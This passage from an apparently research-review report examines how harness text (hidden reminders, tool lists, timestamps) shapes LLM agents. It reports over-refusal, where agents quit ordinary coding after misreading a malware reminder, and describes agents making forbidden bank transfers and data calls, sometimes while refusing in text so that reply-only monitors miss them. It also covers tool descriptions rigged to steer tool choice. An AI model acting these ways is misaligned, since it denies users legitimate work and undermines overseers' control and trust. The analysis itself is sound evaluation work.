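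An account in *Regression*, a discussion of the issue on the forum Hacker News, fits the literal reading. A user of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, described sessions in which the agent examined the code, concluded that it was not malware, and then quit because it took the reminder to forbid writing any code. If that account is right, the agent judged the code correctly and refused because of the missing condition. This would need a different remedy from a cautious model that mistook ordinary code for malware.

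Two of the five subagents carried on, so the text did not always cause a refusal. When a sentence has two plausible readings, a model can choose different ones in different runs. Repetition adds to the risk. For example, if each file read had a 2% chance of triggering a refusal, an agent that read five files would refuse about 10% of the time, and one that read 30 about 45%. Context probably matters too. Another person in the discussion told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and Claude agreed and stopped scanning those files. A subagent often sees only its assignment, without the user's earlier explanations, so it has less reason to doubt the literal reading.

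This is a user's report, not an experiment with a matched control, and people rarely file issues about sessions that went well. Even if the five subagents had been a random sample, three refusals out of five would be compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The evidence for the diagnosis is that the refusals closely match the wording and that a second user independently described the same behavior.

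A third report may have the same cause. Bolt, a service that builds apps with AI, posted an incident notice saying that Opus 4.7 was commenting on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign" and sometimes stopping before the task was done. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output, advised users to switch to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet, and later deployed a fix. Bolt did not mention a reminder, so the link to reminders is a guess. Its advice to switch suggests that the other models handled the same set-up better.

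The issue's title calls the problem a regression, and the Managed Agents user understood that Anthropic had already dealt with it once, after an earlier Hacker News discussion. Neither that user's post nor Bolt's notice includes an explanation from Anthropic. The obvious fix is to state the condition and say that work on other code should continue.

### Reminders in long consumer chats

Anthropic's consumer app has its own version, which users call the long conversation reminder. According to *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, a blog post from Codependent AI by people who use Claude as a companion, the app silently adds it to the end of a user's message once the chat passes a certain length or an automatic classifier flags something. Copies that users have posted contain instructions for Claude to look after people's wellbeing, avoid encouraging self-destructive behavior, skip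 flattery and leave out emojis. The apparent purpose is to keep a long, friendly chat from gradually weakening the model's judgment.

Many complaints are about the sudden change in tone. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald describes Claude turning from a collaborator into a hostile critic and argues that seeing the safety mechanism at work harms users' trust. Codependent AI reports a new wave of complaints in 2026, soon after Anthropic updated its page on safeguards warnings and appeals. The timing does not show that Anthropic had changed the reminder itself.

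Some people also blame the long conversation reminder for Claude's habit of telling users to go to bed, which Noqta (2026), a technology site, says sometimes happened at 8:30 in the morning. Noqta traces the habit to the reminder together with a passage on wellbeing in the system prompt. It quotes an Anthropic employee, Sam McAllister, who called the habit "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. But Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reports that nobody, apparently including Anthropic, fully understood the cause. Claude could equally have sent bedtime messages in the morning because it had no access to the time.

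None of these accounts compares the same chat with and without the reminder, so they can't show how much the reminder changes Claude's tone, or whether it improves or worsens Claude's judgment. A user who has had fifty turns of praise may hear ordinary criticism as hostility. A reminder about self-destructive behavior may also make the model suspicious of a harmless short story. A placebo test could settle this by having the model assess work of known quality late in a long chat.

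The closest controlled evidence suggests that a short message can change a model's tone immediately. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens after a long coding session, reminding the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user. Nearly all of the 23 models they tested returned to their usual impersonal answers, including models that had hardly drifted from them. This is unsurprising because the reminder more or less dictated the answers. In a separate test of formatting rules, the exchange raised compliance by 8 points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure did just as well, so some of a reminder's effect may come from the interruption.

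### Do models tell users about hidden reminders?

Models sometimes mention a reminder without being asked. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude reports hook text that looks like an attack, and the remarks about malicious code in Bolt's app may have been another instance. These cases are good evidence that models can reveal hidden text, but they don't show how often a model receives a reminder and doesn't mention it.

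The evidence on how models answer direct questions about reminders is much weaker. In one user's informal experiment, Claude's visible reasoning referred to an "ethics reminder", and in the next message Claude denied that the reminder existed. Claude may have been concealing the reminder, but it could also have denied receiving one in good faith if the text was no longer in its input. Anthropic now lets developers send system messages that the model sees for only one turn, and Pydantic's default reminders are removed after a single call. As the user acknowledged, Claude could also have made up the reminder.

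A model's confirmation that it received a reminder isn't much stronger evidence. Codependent AI's post describes the long conversation reminder partly in the voice of the AI, as text it reads before replying, but a model can produce such a description from what its user has told it, whether or not a reminder is present. Users can sometimes check opening instructions, because Anthropic publishes one version of the consumer app's prompt in *System prompts*, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. A message that arrives mid-chat and then disappears is harder to check.

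To measure how often a model discloses reminders, an experimenter would ask it the same question in four conditions: with a reminder still in the input, with an expired reminder, with a reminder that includes an instruction to keep it private, and with no reminder. The last condition is essential because it shows how often the model reports a reminder that nobody sent.

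## Does a list of tools change behavior when the tools are not needed?

A harness sends its tool list with every call to the model, whether or not the tools are relevant to the user's request. Some models ignore tools that a question doesn't call for, but others stop answering easy questions when the list contains a tool on the same subject. Tools also give a model new ways to break a rule, and the length, wording and order of the list affect which tool it picks.

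### Easy questions with an unneeded tool

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subject areas, each with its own tool. One question in each pair needs the tool, and the other is an easy question on the same subject that the tool cannot answer. For example, a currency converter comes with a request to convert 100 dollars to euros and a question about the euro's currency code. For a tool that looks up the current weather, the easy question is which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

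Six models went through every pair in four conditions:

1. The question that needs the tool, with the tool available.
2. The easy question, with no tool.
3. The easy question, with the tool available.
4. The easy question, with the tool available and after the model had used it to answer the other question in the pair.

The models were not told to use or avoid the tool. Condition 2 is the matched control for condition 3, and it also shows that the models knew the answers. They answered 98.2% of the easy questions correctly without the tool, but 63.5% when it was available. The table gives each model's results as percentages.

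| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool offered | Correct, tool offered after an earlier call | Called the unneeded tool when first offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 39.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 16.0 |
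| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 65.2 | 76.0 |

When offered a tool it did not need, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed to give about three quarters of its usual answers, although it called the tool in only 39 of 500 trials. Without a tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. With the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Flash-Lite would score nearly full marks on a test that checked only whether a model avoids calling an irrelevant tool. Grok 4.1 Fast called the unneeded tool twice as often and still answered every question.

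Llama 3.3 70B instead called the tool in three quarters of the trials, so many of its failures probably came from trying to make the tool do something it couldn't. A model's size does not predict its losses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Gemini models, lost a third of its answers, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost almost none.

The losses also depended on the subject. With the tool available, the median model answered 91% of the questions about units of measurement but only 37% of those about indefinite integrals, for which the tool computed definite integrals. Paturi and colleagues suggest that the harm grows as the tool's function gets closer to the question. The result for integrals fits this suggestion, but the study covers only ten subjects and has no condition with an unrelated tool. Offering the currency converter with the weather questions would show whether the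 tool has to be related to the question or whether any tool has this effect.

Each model also saw only one tool at a time. A model that sees a single weather tool might reasonably infer that it is working inside a weather app and should stay on topic, although a question about an anemometer would still be on topic. A general-purpose agent with twenty varied tools would have much less reason to infer this, so the losses could be smaller, but the study doesn't test this.

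### Answers lost and recovered

The averages hide many changes in individual answers. Of the 2,945 answers that were correct without a tool, 1,056 became wrong when the tool was available. After an earlier tool call, 410 of those were correct again and 646 were still wrong, but another 232 answers that had stayed correct when the tool was available became wrong. So 642 answers changed between these last two conditions, for a net gain of only 178 correct answers.

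Most of the recoveries came from the two models that had lost the most answers. Llama recovered 165 answers and newly lost 31, and Flash-Lite recovered 99 and newly lost 21. Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 64 and newly lost 81, and Pro recovered 74 and newly lost 86. Paturi and colleagues conclude that an earlier call helps the models that suffered most and harms the ones that suffered least. The evidence that it helps is strong, but the evidence of harm rests on gaps of 17 and 12 answers, which could easily be due to chance.

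Each question ran only once per condition, so some of the 642 changes would probably have happened without a change of condition. Running condition 3 twice would show how many. This matters much less for the main result, because random variation between runs would not reduce the number of correct answers from 497 to 117.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models under test, marked the answers. Paturi and colleagues list only the question and the reply as its inputs, with no answer key. It may have made some mistakes, but any favoritism toward Gemini models would have made their losses look smaller. A more serious limit is that the tested models date from 2024 and 2025 and include no Claude model and none of OpenAI's flagship models. The study shows that an unneeded tool can do great harm, but not how often this happens with current models.

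### Telling the model that tools are optional

Paturi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the system prompt and repeated all four conditions. The instruction describes tools as optional, says that their availability "does not limit your general knowledge", and tells the model to use a tool only when the question requires one and otherwise to answer directly. The table shows percentages without and with the instruction.

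| Model | Easy questions correct, tool offered | Tool questions correct | Tool used when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 → 64.4 | 78.8 → 95.8 | 85.8 → 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 → 93.8 | 98.6 → 94.0 | 99.2 → 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 93.4 | 95.4 → 86.8 | 98.2 → 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 → 95.2 | 84.6 → 79.8 | 94.4 → 72.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 → 97.6 | 86.0 → 85.4 | 99.6 → 89.8 |
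| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 → 83.6 | 35.0 → 87.2 | 100.0 → 99.6 |

Averaged over the six models, accuracy on the easy questions rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Llama gained the most, at 45.6 percentage points. Flash-Lite gained 41.0 points but still failed on more than a third of the questions.

The instruction also made some results worse, mainly for models that didn't need it. GPT-OSS 20B had almost nothing to gain, and with the instruction it stopped using the tool in more than a fifth of the cases where the tool was needed. Grok also used the tool less often when it was needed, and got a few more easy questions wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 28 points on the easy questions but lost almost 9 on the tool questions, although it called the tool as often as before.

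On the tool questions, Llama called the tool in nearly every trial with or without the instruction, yet its correct answers rose from 35% without it to 87% with it. The instruction must have changed what Llama did with the tool, such as the input it supplied or the way it reported the result. Developers cannot assume that an instruction that helps one model won't harm another. They need to test it on their own model, with questions that need the tools and questions that don't.

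### Tools and rule-breaking

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, studied a simulated bank that forbids transfers above $1,000 and also forbids splitting a larger sum into several transfers. They gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, 250 requests in text-only form and again with a working transfer tool. Some requests were plain. Others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed administrative authority or described an emergency. With the tool, the models made or attempted forbidden transfers at these rates:

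| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

In the text-only tests, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral did so for 2% of the requests that claimed authority, 18% of the arithmetic requests and 18% of the emergency requests. Yu and colleagues report in their abstract that both models complied perfectly in text, but the Mistral results contradict this. They conclude that access to tools is a major cause of unsafe behavior.

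Part of this result is true by design. A model with no transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, and the paper describes such violations as "not applicable by design" in the text-only condition. The count of forbidden transfers therefore had to start at zero, so a single violation with the tool would have produced an increase. The text-only figures count bad advice instead. Refusing is also easy for a text-only model, because it can't carry out the request anyway.

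The comparison still suggests that a model can break a rule it knows well enough to cite. In one example, a model without the tool declined to move $2,000 and cited the limit. With the tool, it responded to the same request by proposing two transfers of $1,000 and making both. Some models in long conversations similarly broke rules they could restate accurately.

A fairer control would have the text-only model write a transfer order for a clerk to carry out. The same program could check the orders from both conditions against the same limit. If Llama wrote forbidden orders for 80% of the arithmetic requests, the tool would not be the cause. This seems worth checking because Mistral's violation rate for the emergency requests was 18% both with and without the tool, although the two figures measure different things.

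Yu and colleagues also ran the tool in two versions, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that allowed them. They report that Llama, when given arithmetic requests, attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%, and they infer that blocking hides much of the unsafe behavior. But half of the 100 runs used the blocking version, in which no forbidden transfer could be completed. If the 41% was calculated over all 100 runs, completions would be half of attempts even if Llama behaved identically in both versions.

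### Refusing in text after calling the tool

A model's reply can also differ from its actions within a single run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools for handling records in fields such as medicine, education and law. Most of the requests were adversarial, with tricks such as a false claim of authority, so the overall failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. But the experiment also varied the system prompt, an ordinary part of the harness's text. One version had no special guidance about safety, another told the model to check that each tool call was authorized, and a third encouraged it to call tools proactively.

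Even with the cautious prompt, there were 219 runs out of about 4,500 in which a model made a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final reply. With the proactive prompt, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A monitor that read only the replies would therefore miss many forbidden actions.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe these models as refusing a request while carrying it out, but they scored only the final reply, which comes after all the tool calls. A model may have opened a record, found private data in it and then declined to pass the data on. That is less alarming than a model acting against its own refusal, though in a real system the query would already have run. The experiment had no condition without tools, so we can't tell whether the tool list changed how often the models refused in text.

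The wording of the system prompt had a large effect on how often models made forbidden calls. GPT-5.2 avoided them in 73% of runs with the cautious prompt, 31% with the neutral one and 16% with the proactive one. Claude's figures were 95%, 80% and 74%. Much of this variation reflects how often the models used tools at all. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs. Of the runs in which it called a tool, only 24% had no forbidden calls, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models. DeepSeek V3.2 became safer with the proactive prompt because it called fewer tools, though it is unknown why it did so.

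The control requests give the most useful numbers for non-adversarial messages, because they asked only for permitted information and nobody was trying to mislead the model. Models made calls that the rules forbade in 1.8% of these runs with the neutral prompt and 7.7% with the proactive prompt. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 had to check a single logging setting. It found the setting and then requested the entire configuration, which the rules treat as exposing secrets. DeepSeek made 92 of the 147 forbidden calls, so the average overstates the problem for the other five models.

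### How long should the list be?

A general-purpose agent may have hundreds of tools, most of them irrelevant to any one request. Some harnesses therefore search for relevant tools first and show the model only a shortlist. This saves tokens and removes distractions, but the search can leave out the tool the model needs.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 requests, each of which needed one of 370 tools. A search program ranked the tools for each request. The model then received either the top five or a variable number, 2.2 on average, chosen by a small trained program. When the right tool was on the list, the model chose it 93.1% of the time from the variable lists and 87.1% from the lists of five.

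Those percentages make short lists look better than they were. The variable lists included the right tool for only 76.9% of requests, against 84.2% for the lists of five. Overall, the model chose the right tool for 71.7% of requests with variable lists and 73.3% with lists of five, a difference of about two requests. The 93.1% and 87.1% also come from different sets of requests, because short lists tend to leave out the right tool when the search ranked it low, and those are probably the harder choices.

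The comparison is cleaner for the 78 requests where the search ranked the right tool first, because that tool was then on every list. Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly for 94.9% of them from lists of five and 96.2% from variable lists, a difference of one request. So four unneeded tools did occasionally lead the model to the wrong choice, but trimming the list prevented few of those errors.

With much longer lists, the effect depends more on the model. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested agents on 47 tasks involving simulated apps for messaging, shopping, flights and other services. The full list had more than 300 tools and took up about 30,000 tokens. Adding irrelevant tools markedly lowered the success rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 once the list passed 300, but hardly changed those of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4. All four models are now old, but the two that were hardly affected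 are the newer ones, so long lists may distract current models even less.

Shortening the list made matters much worse on these tasks:

| Tools shown to the model | Gemini 3 Flash, tasks completed | Claude Opus 4, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 55% | 42% |
| 30 tools most similar to the request | 13% | 11% |
| 60 tools most similar to the request | 28% | 25% |
| Tools the model searched for itself | 37% | 26% |

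This is probably because the tools depend on one another. To send a message, an agent may first have to switch on network acceleration, look up the recipient's ID and unblock the contact. A search for tools that resemble the request finds the one that sends messages but misses the others. In Li and colleagues' experiment, letting the model search repeatedly helped, but its searches still had to describe the tools it needed.

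*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) found a similar pattern with 100 invented tools and 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. Four models completed an average of 83% of the tasks when the harness showed every tool, 61% when it showed the five best keyword matches, and 99% when it showed only the tool needed for the next step. The gain from 83% to 99% came mostly from weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite already completed every task when shown all 100 tools.

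The 99% is closer to an upper limit than to what developers can expect. The harness worked out the next step from what each tool required and produced, then offered the model only one tool. A harness that can plan this well leaves the model little to decide except the details of the call. Changing the list at every step may also prevent the provider from reusing earlier computation, since the list usually sits near the start of the prompt. But Babu and Iyer report that offering one tool instead of all of them cut usage from about 24,600 tokens per task to 2,400.

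For a capable model, unneeded tools on a long list mostly waste tokens, and a poor shortlist is the greater risk to the task. These experiments all used tasks that required a tool, so they don't contradict the losses on easy questions. None tested whether a list of 300 tools stops a model from answering questions it already knows the answer to.

### Wording and order

When several tools can do the same job, small differences in the list can determine which one the model uses. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with two copies of the same tool. When the copies had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the one listed first in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. The small model Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second copy.

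Faghih and colleagues then changed the description of one copy and tested each case with the copies in both orders, so that neither gained an advantage from its position. These are the results for GPT-4.1. The figures for naming Google add up to more than 100% because the model could call both copies.

| Change to the description | Used the changed copy | Used the original |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective and asks for use whenever possible | 78% | 11% |
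| States that the tool is actively maintained | 80% | 19% |
| Names Google as the developer | 67% | 47% |
| Adds a usage example | 47% | 42% |
| Uses a more professional tone | 51% | 46% |

The effects vary by model. Naming Google made no difference to Qwen2.5-7B. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was the most sensitive to the claim of effectiveness. It used the changed copy in 87% of cases and the original in none, so reasoning before answering does not always prevent the effect.

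Some of these changes mislead the model, such as calling one of two identical tools the most effective. Others, such as noting that a tool is actively maintained, may just describe the tool. Both claims heavily shifted which tool the model chose. Its chance of making a correct call stayed at about 80%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would not notice the shift. It could still matter to the user if one tool is slower, costs more or sends data to another company.

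Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked for the same problem in descriptions that nobody had altered. They collected ten groups of five interchangeable online services, for purposes such as weather forecasts and translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Seven models received every request five times, with the list rotated so that each service came first once. The measure of bias compares the share of choices that each service received, Pᵢ, with the one fifth it would receive if the model chose evenly:

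bias = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/5| + |P₂ − 1/5| + … + |P₅ − 1/5|)

The result is the fraction of choices that would have to move to another service to make the shares equal. It is 0 if the model uses all five equally and 0.8 if it always uses the same one. The same formula, applied to list positions instead of services, measures position bias. A model that always picked the first service listed would score 0 for service and 0.8 for position.

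Every model had a substantial bias of at least one kind. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.25 for service bias and 0.50 for position bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.37 and 0.33. Qwen3 235B had the lowest average, with 0.33 for service and 0.17 for position. Models tended to rely on position when no service stood out. The best predictor of which service a model chose was how closely its description matched the user's request, and small changes to descriptions could shift the choice considerably.

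Choosing the service whose description fits best is not obviously a mistake, even if the others would work equally well, because the model has little else to judge by. The list doesn't show which services are fast or reliable. Position bias is harder to defend, because the order of a tool list usually carries no information.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy in which the harness chooses the tool instead of the model. The harness filters the list down to the tools that can do the job, then picks one at random. This spreads the work evenly among providers, but it only makes sense if the tools are equivalent, and a random pick is no more likely to find the fastest or cheapest tool than any other. If the developers know which tool is best, they can leave the duplicates out of the list.

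## Do timestamps and elapsed-time readings change decisions?

An agent often has to decide whether to repeat a tool call. Suppose an agent looks up a share price, and the user later asks how many shares 1,000 dollars would buy. After two minutes, the old price is good enough for a rough answer, but after two days the agent should look it up again. If the user is about to place an order, even a two-minute-old price may be too old. The right choice depends on how much time has passed, how quickly that kind of fact changes and how serious a mistake would be. A model has no clock of its own, so without a timestamp from the harness it can't determine how much time has passed.

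Checking again every time is not a good solution, because a second check often finds nothing new and can lower an agent's success rate. *TwinHash* (2026) found that 28.6% of web queries returned different results over 65 days, but 97% of repeated searches within a task returned identical ones. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) found that querying the environment a second time lowered agents' success rate by 9 percentage points when their information was current and raised it by 13 points (95% interval 4 to 22) when it was out of date. Most of the gain remained when the harness hid the new information from the agent, so an improvement after a second check doesn't prove that the agent used what it found.

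A model may mishandle timestamps by ignoring a time that should change its decision or by reacting to a date that should make no difference.

### Deciding whether to call a tool again

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied the first failure with a dataset called TicToc. Of the 76 scenarios they designed, 29 involve facts that hardly change (such as airline baggage rules), 25 involve facts that change now and then (hotel availability), and 22 involve facts that can change within seconds or minutes (stock prices). They wrote four example conversations per scenario, and GPT-4o generated more. In each conversation, the assistant gets information from a tool, and the user ends by asking a question that the assistant could answer from that result. GPT-4.1 and then human reviewers removed flawed conversations, leaving 1,864.

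Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how long the user waits before the last question. The typical waits are:

| How fast the facts change | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each version on a four-point scale from "answer directly" to "call the tool". Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which people were confident, so the test leaves out the hard cases. The paper reports that people wanted a tool call in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in 1,904, but it describes the scale inconsistently, so the two counts may be swapped.

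The score is the average of two rates:

alignment = ½ × (share of "call" cases where the model called + share of "answer" cases where it did not call)

A model scores 50% if it always calls the tool, never calls it, or guesses at random. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. The models could hardly have done better, because the three versions of a conversation differ only in their times. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved the most.

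Timestamps increased tool calls for most models, both when people wanted a call and when they did not. A model that understood the times would have made more calls in the first case and fewer in the second. The experiment had no placebo, such as a message number of the same length, so part of the increase may come from the extra text. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when a similar amount of time had passed, which suggests that they partly judged a result's age by how many messages had followed it.

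The models seem to have rarely considered time. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp, and only 9% to 16% contained any word about time. Calculating the elapsed time was not the main difficulty, since most models did no better when Cheng and colleagues stated it directly ("2 minutes passed"), and the others gained at most 4 points.

Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies. A line in the system prompt telling the model to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to check again helped o3 and o4-mini substantially, but helped most other models little or not at all. The third remedy was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the preferred of two responses. Cheng and colleagues used it to train five open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 50 scenarios, then tested them on the other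 26. The paper reports very large gains for all five. What the models learned carried over to new subjects, but the waits in the test followed the same pattern as those in training, so the models may partly have learned that three minutes is usually short and three months is usually long.

### Preparing for an appointment that has passed

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones make a similar mistake. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who books a medical check-up for 6 May and saves notes on how to prepare. On 5 June, the user returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan the evening. A good reply would treat the appointment as past and ask what happened, because the record doesn't show whether the user went.

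Su and colleagues collected 940 responses in Chinese from five models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. When the prompt didn't give the date, the agents reliably checked the clock. Many then noted in their reasoning that the user's appointment had passed, but still advised the user to prepare for it.

The error disappeared when the harness stated the current date, the date of the appointment and the fact that it had passed. Stating the elapsed time worked much less well for Cheng and colleagues, probably because a model told that "2 minutes passed" must still judge how quickly a price goes out of date. A harness can easily compare two dates, but it would need detailed information about each tool to state when its results expire. Stating that the appointment had passed did not guarantee good advice, because agents that stopped treating it as upcoming often assumed that the user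 had attended.

### Negotiating against a deadline

When an agent has a deadline, the time it has left changes at every step. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, including salary, bonus and vacation. The agents had four, five or six minutes, and both knew that each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute. In one condition, they learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, each turn also began with the time left, such as "137 seconds left".

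GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when given only the time limit and in 97 of 300 when also given the time left. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the agents accepted 0.6% of them when given only the limit and 4.5% when also given the time left.

The model could negotiate quickly. When it had a message limit instead of a time limit, it closed 98% to 100% of deals within five to nine messages. Its messages in the timed negotiations averaged 93 words, or about 37 seconds of speech, so even the four-minute limit left room for about six. The model had enough information to work out how many messages would fit, but it did not pace itself accordingly.

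Other models varied widely. These are the percentages of negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Model | Limit stated once | Time left shown each turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0 | 3.0 |

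The near-zero deal rates of GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B are weak evidence about timing, because both models spent so long thinking that they had time for only a few messages. The countdown also made no difference to Qwen3-8B without reasoning, and that result is more informative because the model closed nearly a third of its deals.

In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues added a placebo-like condition in which every turn repeated the original time limit without giving the time left. They also reran the first two conditions in case the models had changed.

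| Model | Limit stated once | Time left shown each turn | Limit repeated each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | 68.0 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 28.0 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 | 23.0 | 6.7 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the changing number rather than the deadline reminder. But GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals when a line on every turn said that the deadline was approaching and to act with urgency than it did with the countdown. That line is the same on every turn, so it contains no information about the time left, and in other negotiations it could push an agent to accept a poor offer when it still has minutes left to negotiate.

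Telling models to estimate the elapsed time themselves had mixed results. GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal closure rate rose from 1.7% to 35.7%, above the 23.7% it reached with the countdown. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 43.3% to 55.7%, while GPT-5-mini's fell from 16.3% to 14.3%. At least one model could therefore track time well enough to close more deals, but it did so only when told to.

### Urgent questions and a ticking bomb

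In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested time pressure on six open models that are now old. In one experiment, they added a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 questions. Answers became 10.6% shorter on average for commonsense questions, 8.4% for school mathematics and 5.5% for difficult science questions. Accuracy barely changed on the two easier sets and mostly rose on the science questions. Qwen-2.5-72B went from 48.2% to 52.1% on the science set, but this is only about eight more correct answers out of 198.

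Wang and colleagues call this "temporal empathy". A simpler explanation is that people who say they are in a hurry usually want a short answer, and a model can learn that without any sense of time. A plain request for brevity would have been a useful control.

The countdown in their game BombRush is closer to a harness message. The model has to find a hidden bomb on an 8 × 8 grid, and each turn it sees how many seconds are left. Its reasoning uses up the time, for example at five seconds per 500 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per step as the time ran down, but their output stayed steady in a version without a time limit. Qwen-2.5-72B was brief throughout and changed little.

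A third experiment asked models which of two replies had taken longer to generate, with timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B answered correctly in 27% of cases and the reasoning model QwQ-32B in 99%. Reasoning helped a great deal here but hardly helped in TicToc, probably because this question asked about time directly, while in TicToc the models had to infer that time mattered.

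### Working for a set time

The most recent evidence comes from *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026), which tested three current agents in their own harnesses on 222 tasks, ranging from science questions to software projects. Each prompt ended with a request to work for a certain time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and each agent did every task with three different requested times. The agents could check the time at any point.

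| Measure | Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | GPT-6 Astra (Codex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical factor by which runs missed the request | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Typical factor by which forecasts missed | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task took. Whether a run was on time depended more on the model than on the harness. On a smaller set of tasks, Fable was on time in 5% of runs in Claude Code and 1% in Codex, while Astra was on time in 61% of runs in Codex and 27% in Claude Code. The runs with swapped harnesses (Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code) also went through a different provider, which may account for part of Astra's drop.

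Some of Fable's overruns happen because it tends to think before it first checks the clock, then count from that check. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the time to pace itself, and answered at 15 minutes. If the harness had put a timestamp on the request, Fable could have worked out at that first check that it was already late. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not test adding a timestamp.

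An agent can also finish on time without using the time well. In 158 Astra runs with usable records, the agent slept 14 times after it appeared to have finished, and it rechecked earlier work in 74 runs. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but it improved the score on only about a quarter of tasks. An agent that stops when it has finished may therefore serve many users better than one that tries to fill the requested time, unless they need it to keep going.

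Agents usually overestimated how long they would take when they had no set time. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, while the median task took 6 to 13. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found larger errors, with agents' estimates 5 to 10 times too high. The three agents were far more accurate when they looked back on a finished session with timestamps. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07, which rose to 5.4 after the experimenters removed the timestamps and other clues about time. For Fable and Astra, the factor rose to about 2.6. Current models can clearly use timestamps when a question is about time.

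### Dates that should not matter

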